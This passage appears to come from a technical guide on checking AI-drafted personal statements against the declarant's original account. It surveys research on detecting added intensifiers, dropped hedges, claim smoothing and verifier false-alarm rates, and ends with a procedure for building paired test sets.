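The test also depends on the verifier rejecting words that the account merely suggests, and readers often accept such words when they are adjectives. Pavlick and Callison-Burch took sentences from news, image captions, online forums and fiction, inserted one adjective into each, and asked people whether the new sentence was still true. Three people rated each pair of sentences from 1 (definite contradiction) to 5 (definite entailment). The researchers kept 5,560 pairs after removing those that made no sense or on which no two people agreed.

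In the captions, most adjectives added information. In the forum posts, however, readers thought that the adjective added nothing to the noun in 36% of the adjective–noun pairs. They tended to accept adjectives that describe a typical example of the noun, such as "little" for a baby or "sandy" for a beach. They also tended to assume that anything worth mentioning is important, so they took problems to be current and huge.

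The second pattern is a risk in complaints. If a tenant says "I had a problem with the boiler" and the draft says "I had a serious problem with the boiler", many readers will feel that the tenant said it was serious, since people seldom complain about trivial problems. A court may need to decide how serious the problem was, so the word "serious" needs a source.

An adjective also seems more natural in a sentence written around it. In a pilot with 500 adjective–noun pairs, readers were more likely to call an adjective implied if it was in the original text than if the researchers had inserted it. For example, the phrase "investor confidence" makes it clear that "the system" is the financial system. An AI system may similarly write a paragraph that makes "serious" seem obvious. The verifier should therefore judge the adjective against the account, without the surrounding draft.

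For about 5% of pairs, readers said that the noun alone contradicted the version with the adjective, but that the version with the adjective entailed the noun. These two answers are logically incompatible. A verifier trained on human judgements may also give both, so the check should send such cases to the reviewer.

The automatic systems of the time did badly. The best got 87% of the test pairs right, compared with 93% for people and 85% for always answering "not implied". *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) repeated the test on twelve older open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Three had the same weighted F1, 78.5%, which a model would get by answering "not implied" every time. Versions trained to follow instructions often did worse. Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 77.6% to 20.9%, and the smallest Gemma 2 model from 78.5% to 29.6%. These results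 are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but they give anyone running a small verifier on a private server reason to test it on inserted adjectives first.

### Comparing hedges and intensifiers word by word

A simple program can find many changes of degree by comparing each claim with its matched passage against lists of words:

| Group | Examples | Flag if |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | very, severely, extremely | The draft has one and the account does not |
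| Extent | completely, always, every time | The draft has one and the account does not |
| Certainty | definitely, clearly, undoubtedly | The draft has one and the account does not |
| Hedges | I think, maybe, as far as I remember | The account has one and the draft does not |
| Approximation | about, roughly, or so | The account has one and the draft does not |
| Source | Sam told me, apparently | The account has one and the draft does not |

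Research on scientific writing provides some evidence for these groups. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which scores how far scientific claims overstate their evidence, reports that words of certainty, such as "will" and "guaranteed", and words of extent, such as "fully", "completely" and "exactly", became more common as overstatement increased. Verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate" became slightly less common, so they would be a poor warning sign.

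The program should compare the two texts rather than just count strong words in the draft. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that confident language does not establish that a claim is overstated. If the declarant said "I'm absolutely certain it was him", then "absolutely certain" in the draft is supported. The paper also notes that cautious wording can correct an overclaim, preserve a real limitation or introduce a doubt that was not in the source. The program should therefore also use the lists to find hedges that appear only in the draft.

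Words with similar meanings need to count as matches. Replacing "I think" with "I believe", or "really" with "very", changes little. Speech also contains words that look like hedges or intensifiers but add little meaning, such as "like", "really" and "just" in "I was, like, really just leaving". Other words are ambiguous, such as "quite", which can mean "fairly" or "completely". A language model can judge these cases after the program has found them.

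Word lists miss intensity that is part of a word's own meaning. "Devastated" is much stronger than "upset" but contains no separate intensifier, and no list of adverbs will catch "ignored". The deletion test has the same limit. The lists need little computation, are predictable and are easy to explain to a court, so they are worth running alongside a verifier, but they can't replace one.

### Putting strength on a scale

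Entailment gives a yes or a no, whereas degree and certainty come in steps. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, compared the main finding of a scientific paper with the press release about it. Experts had placed each sentence on a scale of causal strength:

- 0: there is no relationship
- 1: two things are correlated
- 2: one thing may cause the other
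- 3: one thing causes the other

A press release exaggerates a finding when it states it at a higher level of strength than the paper's abstract does, and downplays it when the level is lower. Of 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts, 144 press releases exaggerated the finding, 113 downplayed it and 406 kept the same strength.

A program can learn to label the pair directly, or it can grade each sentence separately and compare the levels. Wright and Augenstein tested direct labelling by training a small model on 100 labelled pairs and 200 sentences graded for strength. It reached an F1 of 47%, compared with 29% for ordinary training. That is too low for practical use, though current models should do better. The definition is still useful because it makes the reason for each flag explicit.

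A builder can write a similar scale for certainty, such as "maybe" at 1, "I think" at 2, a plain statement at 3 and "I am certain" at 4. The account's "I think two others got moved" is at level 2 and the draft's "Two others got moved" is at level 3, so the check flags the draft. The two-way test got this pair wrong. Intensity needs a separate scale, and its steps are less clear. Most people would put "devastated" above "upset", but may disagree about whether "distressed" belongs on the same level as "upset".

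Grading each text alone can miss changes in certainty between them. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) uses an existing model to rate the certainty of each sentence from 1 to 6, then averages the ratings over the whole response. In a statement, that average would hide the loss of one "I think" among forty plain sentences. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested estimators of this kind on sentences whose certainty they had deliberately changed. The estimators gave nearly everything a high score and did not reliably detect the changes.

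Belem and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts directly:

1. The model receives the original and the rewritten text as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which.
2. It considers the signs of certainty in each, then chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B".
3. It repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order, because models can favour whichever text comes first.
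4. If the answers agree in direction but not in size, the method keeps the milder one. If they disagree in direction, it counts the pair as a tie.

They used it to measure how five fairly small models changed single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. Across all the rewriting tasks, most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. Instructing the models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it.

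Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A statement may also go through several rewrites if someone keeps asking the AI to "make this clearer". The check should compare every version with the person's account, because each change may look too small to flag when a version is compared only with the one before.

People find certainty hard to judge. When 129 people compared 240 pairs, their agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more annotator, but its answer is weak support for any single flag. A written rule that the draft must keep every hedge in the account would probably produce more consistent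 labels than asking people which sentence sounds more certain.

The same blind comparison could detect changes in tone. The model would receive "She put me on the late shift" and "She dumped me on the late shift", and pick the one that makes Dana look worse. Belem and colleagues validated their scale only for certainty, so a builder would have to test the tone comparison on labelled pairs of neutral and evaluative words.

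### SmoothScore

A scale can also measure how much an entire conclusion overstates its evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied reports that AI systems write after reading many documents. They call it smoothing when a report turns mixed or limited evidence into a more decisive conclusion. Their method, SmoothScore, has five steps:

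1. A language model extracts the main conclusions of the report with their hedges and limits.
2. A "support agent" searches each cited document for evidence in favour of a conclusion, and a "skeptic agent" searches for anything that contradicts, limits or qualifies it.
3. The method identifies the aspects of the conclusion that the documents discuss.
4. It sorts the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point appear together.
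5. A judge, GPT-5, scores the conclusion from 1 to 5 by the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the evidence.

A score of 1 means no repair and 2 means adding a caveat. At 3, the conclusion needs a material change to its scope, comparison, cause or confidence. At 4 it needs substantial narrowing or rebalancing, and at 5 it needs replacing. Singha Roy and colleagues treat 3 and above as material smoothing. They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four sets, calculated from their figures:

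| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 22.7–31.6% | 1.9–4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 24.8–27.4% | 1.2–2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 44.7–54.0% | 2.7–8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46.1–59.5% | 5.4–9.1% |
| QUEST | 55.2–73.0% | 11.6–23.0% |
| DR Tulu | 58.8–68.5% | 7.1–13.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85.0–93.4% | 22.5–35.4% |

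Every system therefore overstated at least 22% of its main conclusions on every set, according to the judge. Two of the researchers checked the judge by scoring 73 claims themselves, without knowing which system had written them. The judge gave the same score as the first researcher 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other about as often, giving the same score 58% of the time and scores within one point 96% of the time.

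Agreement within one point is a generous measure on a five-point scale, because it can count a 2 and a 3 as agreeing, although they fall on either side of the line between minor and material smoothing. The first researcher gave 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more, so some of the flagged claims are debatable. The judge's bias also varied by system. On average, it scored Luna lower than the researcher did (1.71 against 1.96) and Gemini higher (3.04 against 2.71). The general finding and the broad ranking look sound, but the exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried as an alternative judge, matched the researcher's score on only 19% of claims.

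The percentages should not be applied to personal statements, because a research agent has to weigh dozens of documents and may not have read them. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. A system that drafts a statement is normally given the whole account. That should help, but it isn't enough without clear instructions. When Sonnet 5 received the full documents, the share of its claims scoring 3 or more fell from 61% to 51%, and it fell to 25% when the model was also told to match its confidence to the evidence.

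The repair scale suits statements better than the original scoring rules do. Under the judge's prompt, an intensifier should not affect the score unless correcting it changes the main conclusion, so "severely" would often pass. A builder who borrows the scale should remove that rule, flag everything above 1, and use the score only to decide which flags the reviewer sees first.

### When the instruction is only to tidy

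A model can change the meaning of a text even when asked for only small edits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay by hand after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with one of five instructions, including one that asked for minimal edits and one that asked for grammar corrections only.

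Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the use of each part of speech by less than 5%. In general revisions, the models also used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones.

In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed a student's conclusion that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". It dropped "perhaps" and added that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages". The edit removed a hedge, added an intensifier and gave a sceptical conclusion a hopeful ending, which is the kind of change that matters most in a statement.

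The expert comments invited changes to content, which conflicts with an instruction to edit minimally. A plain request to fix the grammar of a statement might therefore produce smaller changes. Argumentative essays also give a model more room for rhetoric than a list of events does. Adjectives and pronouns are still easy to count in statements. A sharp rise in adjectives is a reason to read the draft closely, and a fall in pronouns may mean that phrases such as "I think" and "she told me" were removed.

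Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay, some with an AI assistant. Those who relied on it heavily said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as those who wrote alone. A declarant's satisfaction with a draft is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful.

Peer reviews of scientific papers are a closer comparison because they are short documents in which a named person gives their own judgement. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had language models polish reviews that people had written by 2017. The models sometimes added new content. The prompt encouraged this when it included the paper under review, did not explicitly tell the models to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the original review, which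 the models treated as a target.

In one case, the reviewer wrote that the results "look good" but admitted to not being an expert in the area. The "polished" review recommended rejection, said the experiments did not show a significant advance, and asked for more detailed studies. The prompt had no explicit instruction to preserve the content.

To find such additions at scale, Saha and colleagues gave Gemini each original and its polished version and asked whether the polishing had added any technical information. The check excluded new material in the summary section, where a model might only be describing the paper more fully. On 50 pairs, half of which Gemini had marked as containing new content, its answers matched the agreed human labels 88% of the time. Kappa was 0.68 between two people judging the same pairs, and 0.76 between Gemini and each of them.

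The three risks also apply to statements. A sentencing guideline or the other side's letter, attached to the prompt, can supply material just as the attached paper can. A request for "a two-page statement" from half a page of notes encourages padding. Saha and colleagues excluded polished reviews more than 1.25 times as long as the original, and a similar limit would be a useful warning when the declarant wrote the account. It would help little when the account is an interview transcript, which is usually much longer than the statement.

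Their question to the judge is about technical information, which does not include an added "severely" or a dropped "I think". For statements, the question should be whether the draft says anything new, or says the same thing more strongly, more certainly or with more blame.

### What the draft leaves out

The employee's draft omits "I think two others got moved as well", and this omission alone strengthens the claim of retaliation. A reviewer who only checks the draft's claims against the account cannot find the omission, because no claim in the draft corresponds to the missing sentence.

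The check must therefore also run from the account to the draft:

1. The splitter divides the account into claims and keeps every hedge and condition.
2. The verifier tests whether the draft supports each of them, so the draft now serves as the evidence.
3. For each claim that the draft does not support, a language model decides whether a reader who knew it would understand any part of the draft differently or believe it less.
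4. The check shows those claims to the reviewer beside the part of the draft they affect.

Applied by hand to the employee's account, the reverse check gives these results:

| Account | Does the draft support it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I emailed Dana on 3 March and asked for Friday off | Yes | Pass |
| She didn't reply | Yes, because "ignored" implies it | Pass |
| On 6 March she put me on the late shift | Yes, from "three days later" | Pass |
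| I'd told her in February that I pick my son up at five | No, only that she knew | Flag |
| I think two others got moved as well | No | Flag |
| I was upset | Yes, because "severely distressed" implies it | Pass |

In the fourth row, the draft kept the conclusion, "she knew", but left out the evidence for it. The forward check flags the conclusion. The reverse check is useful here too, because it finds the fact that should replace the conclusion.

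Step 3 is necessary because most omissions are harmless. An interview with a talkative witness will contain a lot that the statement doesn't need. If the check flagged every omission, the reviewer would soon stop reading the flags.

The skeptic agent in SmoothScore is a useful model for that step. It rates how much each finding should constrain the claim, and it is told that finding nothing is a common and correct result. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both agents' evidence to the systems that had written the reports, the revised reports scored 4.4 points higher for Luna and 12.0 points higher for Sonnet 5 on expert-written criteria. The agents evidently found something useful, but the experiment doesn't show how much they missed.

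For a statement, the model has to look for more than contradictions, since the two other moves only weaken the claim of retaliation without contradicting it. It should also look for other explanations, the declarant's own part in the events, and anything that makes an event less serious or less certain. If an account says "He pushed me, but I'd grabbed his phone", a draft that says only "He pushed me" is accurate but gives a different picture of the quarrel.

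The reverse check should run again after the reviewer corrects the draft. Even with "in retaliation" deleted, the draft still describes an email about Friday and a change of shift three days later, and a reader may infer the motive from their order. The two other moves are therefore still relevant, and the reviewer should restore them with the employee's own hedge: "I think two others got moved as well."

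## False alarms on legitimate restructuring

A check that flagged every sentence would catch every addition, so a high catch rate means little until the builder knows how often the check also flags faithful sentences. Here is a faithful version of the employee's account:

> "In February I told my manager, Dana, that I pick my son up at five. On 3 March I emailed her to ask for Friday off, but she did not answer. Three days later she put me on the late shift. I think two other people got moved too. I was upset."

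Only the last sentence matches the account word for word, yet the draft adds nothing. Any flag on it is a false alarm.

### What a competent drafter changes

A drafter paraphrases, puts events in date order, merges and shortens sentences, and sometimes rewrites a negative sentence as a positive one. Readers generally accept such changes. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), human raters tolerated reordering and word substitutions but strongly penalised unsupported inferences and changes to facts or implied intent.

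Restructuring stops being legitimate when it changes the meaning of the account. Putting events in date order can suggest that one caused the next, and shortening a sentence can remove an "I think". A flag on either change may be correct.

Most of the evidence on these changes comes from three studies. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, and Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, edited summaries in ways meant to preserve their content, then measured how much the verifiers' scores changed. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, used claims labelled by humans, so they could count false alarms.

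| Change | Account | Faithful draft | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "She didn't reply" | "She did not answer" | All three studies |
| Date order | The February conversation comes fourth | It comes first | Ramprasad and Wallace, who shuffled sentences |
| Merging | "I emailed my manager … She didn't reply" | "I emailed her … but she did not answer" | Godbole and Jia, indirectly |
| Shortening | "I think two others got moved as well" | "I think two others got moved" | Ramprasad and Wallace; Mujahid and colleagues |
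| Turning a negative round | "She didn't reply" | "My email went unanswered" | Ramprasad and Wallace; Mujahid and colleagues |

Putting events in date order should cause few false alarms in a check that judges one claim at a time, as long as the splitter has already replaced words such as "she" and "then" with the names and times they refer to. Merging details from different parts of the account is the least studied change. Godbole and Jia tested claims that draw on distant parts of a source, which is similar to merging but not the same.

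A formal statement also contains standard wording, such as the statement of truth, that no account will support. The check should skip any text that exactly matches this wording.

### Harmless edits and real corrections

Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with their source and corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in ways that should not affect accuracy, such as shuffling sentences, shortening, simplifying, paraphrasing and substituting synonyms. A good verifier's score should rise after a correction and barely change after a harmless rewrite.

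They tested six verifiers, including SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently distinguished harmless edits from corrections. SummaC, AlignScore and a trained model called UniEval reacted too strongly to harmless edits, and some verifiers' scores changed more after a harmless edit than after a correction. QuestEval, which compares texts using questions about them, did not respond meaningfully to corrections.

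MiniCheck and UniEval were particularly unreliable with negatives. In one summary, the author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day. In the rewrite, the author did not realise the test was not on the day they thought. The meaning is the same, but rewrites like this often lowered the score.

By contrast, adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised most verifiers' scores about as much as correcting the error did, or more. Even an empty phrase could raise a score. When Ramprasad and Wallace added "The document discusses" to a claim that water has "structural memory", MiniCheck's score rose from 0.005 to 0.49. This is another reason not to give a whole statement a single score.

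These results are average changes in score, so they don't show how many claims fell below the threshold and became false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5, a claim whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.60 still passes, but a much smaller fall from 0.52 to 0.48 causes a false alarm.

### Seven edits on long documents

Mujahid and colleagues extended this method to long documents: science fiction stories, computer science papers and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-4o edited human-written summaries of these documents in seven ways. The researchers then scored each summary sentence against the most similar passages in the source and averaged the results. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck received the full document.

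The table shows average scores on 351 summaries of court judgments. It leaves out two edits, one that made the vocabulary less varied and one that inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. BARTScore measures how likely a model is to write the summary given the source, so its low scores do not mean that every summary failed.

| Verifier | Original | Synonyms | Shortened | Simplified | Paraphrased | Negated |
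|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SummaC (simpler version) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| SummaC (trained version) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

MiniCheck's scores barely changed when GPT-4o paraphrased, shortened or simplified a summary. AlignScore's fell from 0.52 to 0.38 after paraphrasing, which would put it below a threshold of 0.5. Legal text produced the largest shifts overall of the three kinds of document.

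Many of the edits in the negated column probably changed the meaning, so the fall from 0.84 to 0.40 is poor evidence of false alarms. A separate NLI model classified 56% of the sentences in the negated legal summaries as contradicting the original summary, compared with 3% or less for each of the other edits. Mujahid and colleagues regard this as expected, because GPT-4o could spread a negation over several clauses and keep the overall meaning. However, one of their published examples, from the science set, changes "Data-driven neural solvers learn from observations" to "do not learn from observations", and a verifier should lower its score for that change. Sentences written by hand would be a better test of whether negatives cause false alarms.

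The amount of context made a clearer difference. On the unedited legal summaries, AlignScore averaged 0.36 with single source sentences, 0.52 with one neighbouring sentence on each side, and 0.64 with two. MiniCheck rose from 0.47 to 0.60 over the same range, and reached 0.84 in the main test with the full judgment. The summaries had no human labels for accuracy, so higher scores are not necessarily more accurate, but people wrote the summaries from the judgments and most of the sentences are presumably faithful. A verifier that receives too little of the account will probably reject many faithful claims.

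### Measured false-alarm rates

Godbole and Jia tested verifiers on the development set of LLM-AggreFact, which they divided into 14 parts. Their tables are easy to misread because "supported" is the positive class. The true positive rate is the share of supported claims that the verifier passed, and the true negative rate is the share of unsupported claims that it flagged. A reviewer of statements would therefore call their "false negatives" false alarms and their "false positives" misses.

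On ExpertQA, for example, GPT-4-turbo has a reported true positive rate of 68% and a true negative rate of 53%. "Positive" here means a supported claim, whereas it usually means a flagged one. GPT-4-turbo therefore wrongly flagged 32% of the supported claims and caught 53%, not 68%, of the unsupported ones.

This table converts their figures. The interviews are the broadcast interviews in TofuEval.

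| Verifier | False alarms, average | Catch rate, average | False alarms, interviews | Catch rate, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.1% | 65.9% | 3.7% | 40.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 16.0% | 69.4% | 8.4% | 52.5% |
| The same, with the source cut into pieces | 20.5% | 72.3% | 16.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21.0% | 65.3% | 9.7% | 42.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 23.8% | 69.4% | 18.3% | 55.1% |
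| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 29.0% | 75.6% | 25.1% | 62.7% |

GPT-4-turbo raised few false alarms on interviews, but it also missed most of the unsupported claims, so a low false-alarm rate may only mean that a check flags too little.

GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B have nearly the same balanced accuracy but often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 parts, fewer than half the claims that at least one model flagged were flagged by both. Replacing one verifier with another of equal accuracy could therefore give the reviewer a very different list of flagged claims.

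The most troubling result for statements concerns copied wording. Godbole and Jia measured the share of a claim's consecutive word pairs that also appear in the source. When that share was low, verifiers rejected more of the supported claims. When it was high, they missed more of the unsupported ones, and on summaries and long answers they caught only about half of these. An added characterisation often sits in a sentence copied from the account, while a faithful sentence may share few words with it:

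| Sentence in the draft | Word pairs found in the account | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "On 6 March she deliberately put me on the late shift" | 8 of 10 | No |
| "Three days later Dana moved me to the late shift" | 2 of 9 | Yes |

A verifier that relied on overlap alone would pass the first sentence and flag the second.

Splitting the source into pieces also causes false alarms. When Godbole and Jia limited Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B to pieces of 500 tokens and took the best score from any piece, its average false-alarm rate rose from 16.0% to 20.5%. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, the rate rose from 15.7% to 35.7%. Claims whose word pairs were spread over several pieces were affected most. The same problem can occur when a sentence in a statement merges details from different parts of the person's account.

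The catch rate also rose when the source was split into pieces, from 69.4% to 72.3%. This was because the verifier had less evidence and so accepted fewer claims, both supported and unsupported, not because it had become better at recognising additions.

### Results from 2026

The models in those three studies are old. Godbole and Jia used the January 2024 version of GPT-4-turbo, and the newest verifier in the other two studies also dates from 2024. Newer results are more encouraging but harder to apply to statements.

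Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven language models the full text of New York appeal decisions and asked whether each decision supported a short claim about it. The models wrongly rejected 2.2% of the supported claims. Six of the seven rejected 2% or less, while the oldest, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 11%. The models made more mistakes on claims that the decision did not mention, accepting 15.4% as supported. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the fewest (3.7%) and Llama the most (48.8%).

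These are the most relevant recent false-alarm rates, because the texts are legal and the researchers report the two errors separately. But a language model wrote the supported claims directly from the decisions, which probably makes them easier to recognise as supported than a drafter's version of someone's rambling account. On LLM-AggreFact, which mixes human labelling standards, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 27% of supported claims under a strict prompt. The difference between 2% and 27% is too large to predict a check's false-alarm rate from published results.

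*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on paraphrase and added characterisation. The researchers had four language models summarise job applicants' résumés, scored the factual sentences with MiniCheck, and re-examined 50 that scored below 0.6. One researcher judged that 40 were faithful paraphrases, 7 had added evaluative framing and 3 had invented facts. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, working separately, classed 42 and 43 as paraphrases, respectively.

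About four in five of MiniCheck's flags were false alarms. The cutoff of 0.6 was deliberately broad, and a cutoff of 0.5 would have left out some borderline sentences. The result doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because the researchers did not re-examine the sentences that MiniCheck passed. But it shows what a reviewer's list could look like if a small verifier checked a heavily paraphrased draft.

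Shortening a text can cause more false alarms than paraphrasing it if it removes too many words. In *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), an NLI model compared texts with compressed versions designed to mean the same. It wrongly rejected 2.9% of the pairs at the lightest level of compression, 28.6% at the next and 50.0% at the third, with 70 pairs at each level. A finished statement is rarely that terse, but a caseworker's notes often are. Anyone who uses notes as the account should test the verifier on them.

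Formatting differences also cause false alarms. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes an automatic detector of invented figures that raised 7 false alarms in one test, 6 of them because the text gave a correct figure in a form such as "$X million". In another test, 8 of 9 false alarms came from faithful paraphrase. The detector matches patterns, so a language model should do better, but dates, times and sums of money are still easy to convert to a standard form before the comparison.

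Models now agree fairly closely with people when judging factual consistency. *DocScope* (2026) reports a kappa with human labels of about 0.79 for GPT-5.5 and 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7. However, kappa doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements were false alarms or misses.

### When the verifier relies on what it already knows

Language models sometimes judge a claim using information from their training as well as the account, which can lead them to flag a supported claim or miss an unsupported one.

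Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini with Wikipedia articles and with altered versions that contained false facts. For each article, the model scored a summary that matched it and one that did not. The model gave the unsupported summary the higher score 0.2% of the time with the genuine articles and about 3% of the time with the altered ones, where the unsupported summary was true in the real world. The gap between the two scores was also much smaller with the altered articles.

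Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found much larger effects with a harsher test. They replaced the reference answers to quiz questions with wrong ones, often absurd, and told models to grade answers against them. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. Models often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given. Detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem, but GPT-5 lost no more than 3 points on any of the four question sets.

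The risk of a false alarm is greatest when the declarant describes something unusual. If they say that a bank was open on Christmas Day, a verifier may reject a claim that matches their account because it relies on background knowledge that banks are closed that day. Newer models seem much less prone to this error, but including a few unusual facts in the test set will show whether the chosen model makes it.

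Background knowledge can also lead a verifier to accept details that are missing from the source. In one of Demir and Canbaz's cases, the court decision cited a section of New York's traffic law only by number, while the claim described the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. Most of the models accepted the claim, although the decision never used those words. If a witness mentions only the number of a form or a law, a drafting system might add a similar description, and the verifier might accept it.

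### How many flags to expect

The number of false flags in a draft depends on the false-alarm rate and on how many supported claims there are. Let *s* be the number of supported claims, *u* the number of unsupported ones, *F* the false-alarm rate and *C* the catch rate:

expected false flags = *sF*

expected correct flags = *uC*

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − (1 − *F*)<sup>*s*</sup>

The last formula assumes that errors on different claims are independent. Take a draft with 40 claims, of which 4 are unsupported, and a check that catches 80% of unsupported claims:

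| | False-alarm rate 10% | False-alarm rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correct flags | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Expected false flags | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 82% |
| Chance of at least one false flag | 98% | 52% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 10%, more than half the flags would be wrong, because the draft has nine times as many supported claims as unsupported ones. In a better draft with a single unsupported claim, the same check would raise an average of 0.8 correct flags and 3.9 false ones. As the drafting system becomes more accurate, a larger share of the flags will be mistaken, even if the check stays the same.

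Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If a verifier rejects one sentence for using "Dana" where the account has "my manager", it may reject five others for the same reason. The expected number of false flags stays the same, but they will cluster in some drafts and leave others with none.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports results close to those in the 10% column. The best of four set-ups caught 47 of 59 cases (80%), and human auditors found that 50.6% of its flags were correct.

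A test set made up mostly of invented sentences can hide a high false-alarm rate. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* (Marturi and Elwazzan, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.95 for detecting invented sentences. But about nine in ten sentences in the test were invented, so flagging everything would have scored about the same. The reported precision and recall imply that the system wrongly flagged more than half of the genuine sentences. Most claims in a statement are supported, and a check with that false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 20 of 36 supported claims.

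### Building a paired test set

Pairs like those suggested for testing added motives can also measure false alarms on restructuring, if the faithful version is a restructured draft. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend something similar for testing summaries, with several versions of each summary, some faithful and some not. For statements, the procedure could be:

1. Collect accounts like those the check will receive, with the declarants' permission or with invented details in place of real ones. Include messy interviews as well as tidy emails.
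2. For each account, have a competent drafter write a restructured draft that adds nothing. A second person compares it with the account and corrects any mistake.
3. Copy the draft and add one characterisation. Record its type and the exact words.
4. Run the full check on both versions, including the splitter and the matching, because either can cause errors that the verifier alone would not.
5. Compare the flags with the record, and count false alarms for each kind of restructuring and misses for each kind of addition.

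These pairs come from the employee's account:

| Restructuring | Faithful version | Copy with one change | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "She did not answer." | "She did not bother to answer." | Evaluative wording |
| Date order | "In February I told Dana that I pick my son up at five. On 6 March she put me on the late shift." | The same, ending "regardless" | Knowledge |
| Merging | "I emailed Dana on 3 March, and on 6 March she put me on the late shift." | The same, with "so" in place of "and" | Causal link |
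| Shortening | "I think two others got moved." | "Two others got moved." | Raised certainty |
| Negative turned round | "My email went unanswered." | "My urgent email went unanswered." | Intensifier |

The fourth change removes words instead of adding them, but it belongs in the set because the draft still claims more than the account does. As in the test for motives, some accounts should contain the characterisation, such as "urgent", in the declarant's own words.

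The builder should count a pair as correct only if the verifier passes the faithful version and flags the added words in the other. A verifier that handles negatives badly might reject the faithful version, "My email went unanswered". It would also reject the copy that adds "urgent", and an ordinary catch rate would count that as a success. Scoring the two as a pair shows that the verifier did not detect the addition.

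A language model can write many of the pairs, but a person has to read them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that generates this kind of test and lets a reviewer accept, edit or reject each item. It makes paraphrases, longer and shorter versions, reformatted versions, and copies that should reverse the verdict. In one trial, the tool altered records of AI agents' actions to introduce violations, and people had to edit 14 of the 16 results. Simple rewrites of short texts needed no corrections.

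In their tests, judges were also often less stable after layout changes, such as extra spaces and blank lines, than after paraphrase. The samples were tiny, mostly ten items per test, but layout changes are easy to include in testing. A check should give the same verdict whether or not the draft has numbered paragraphs.

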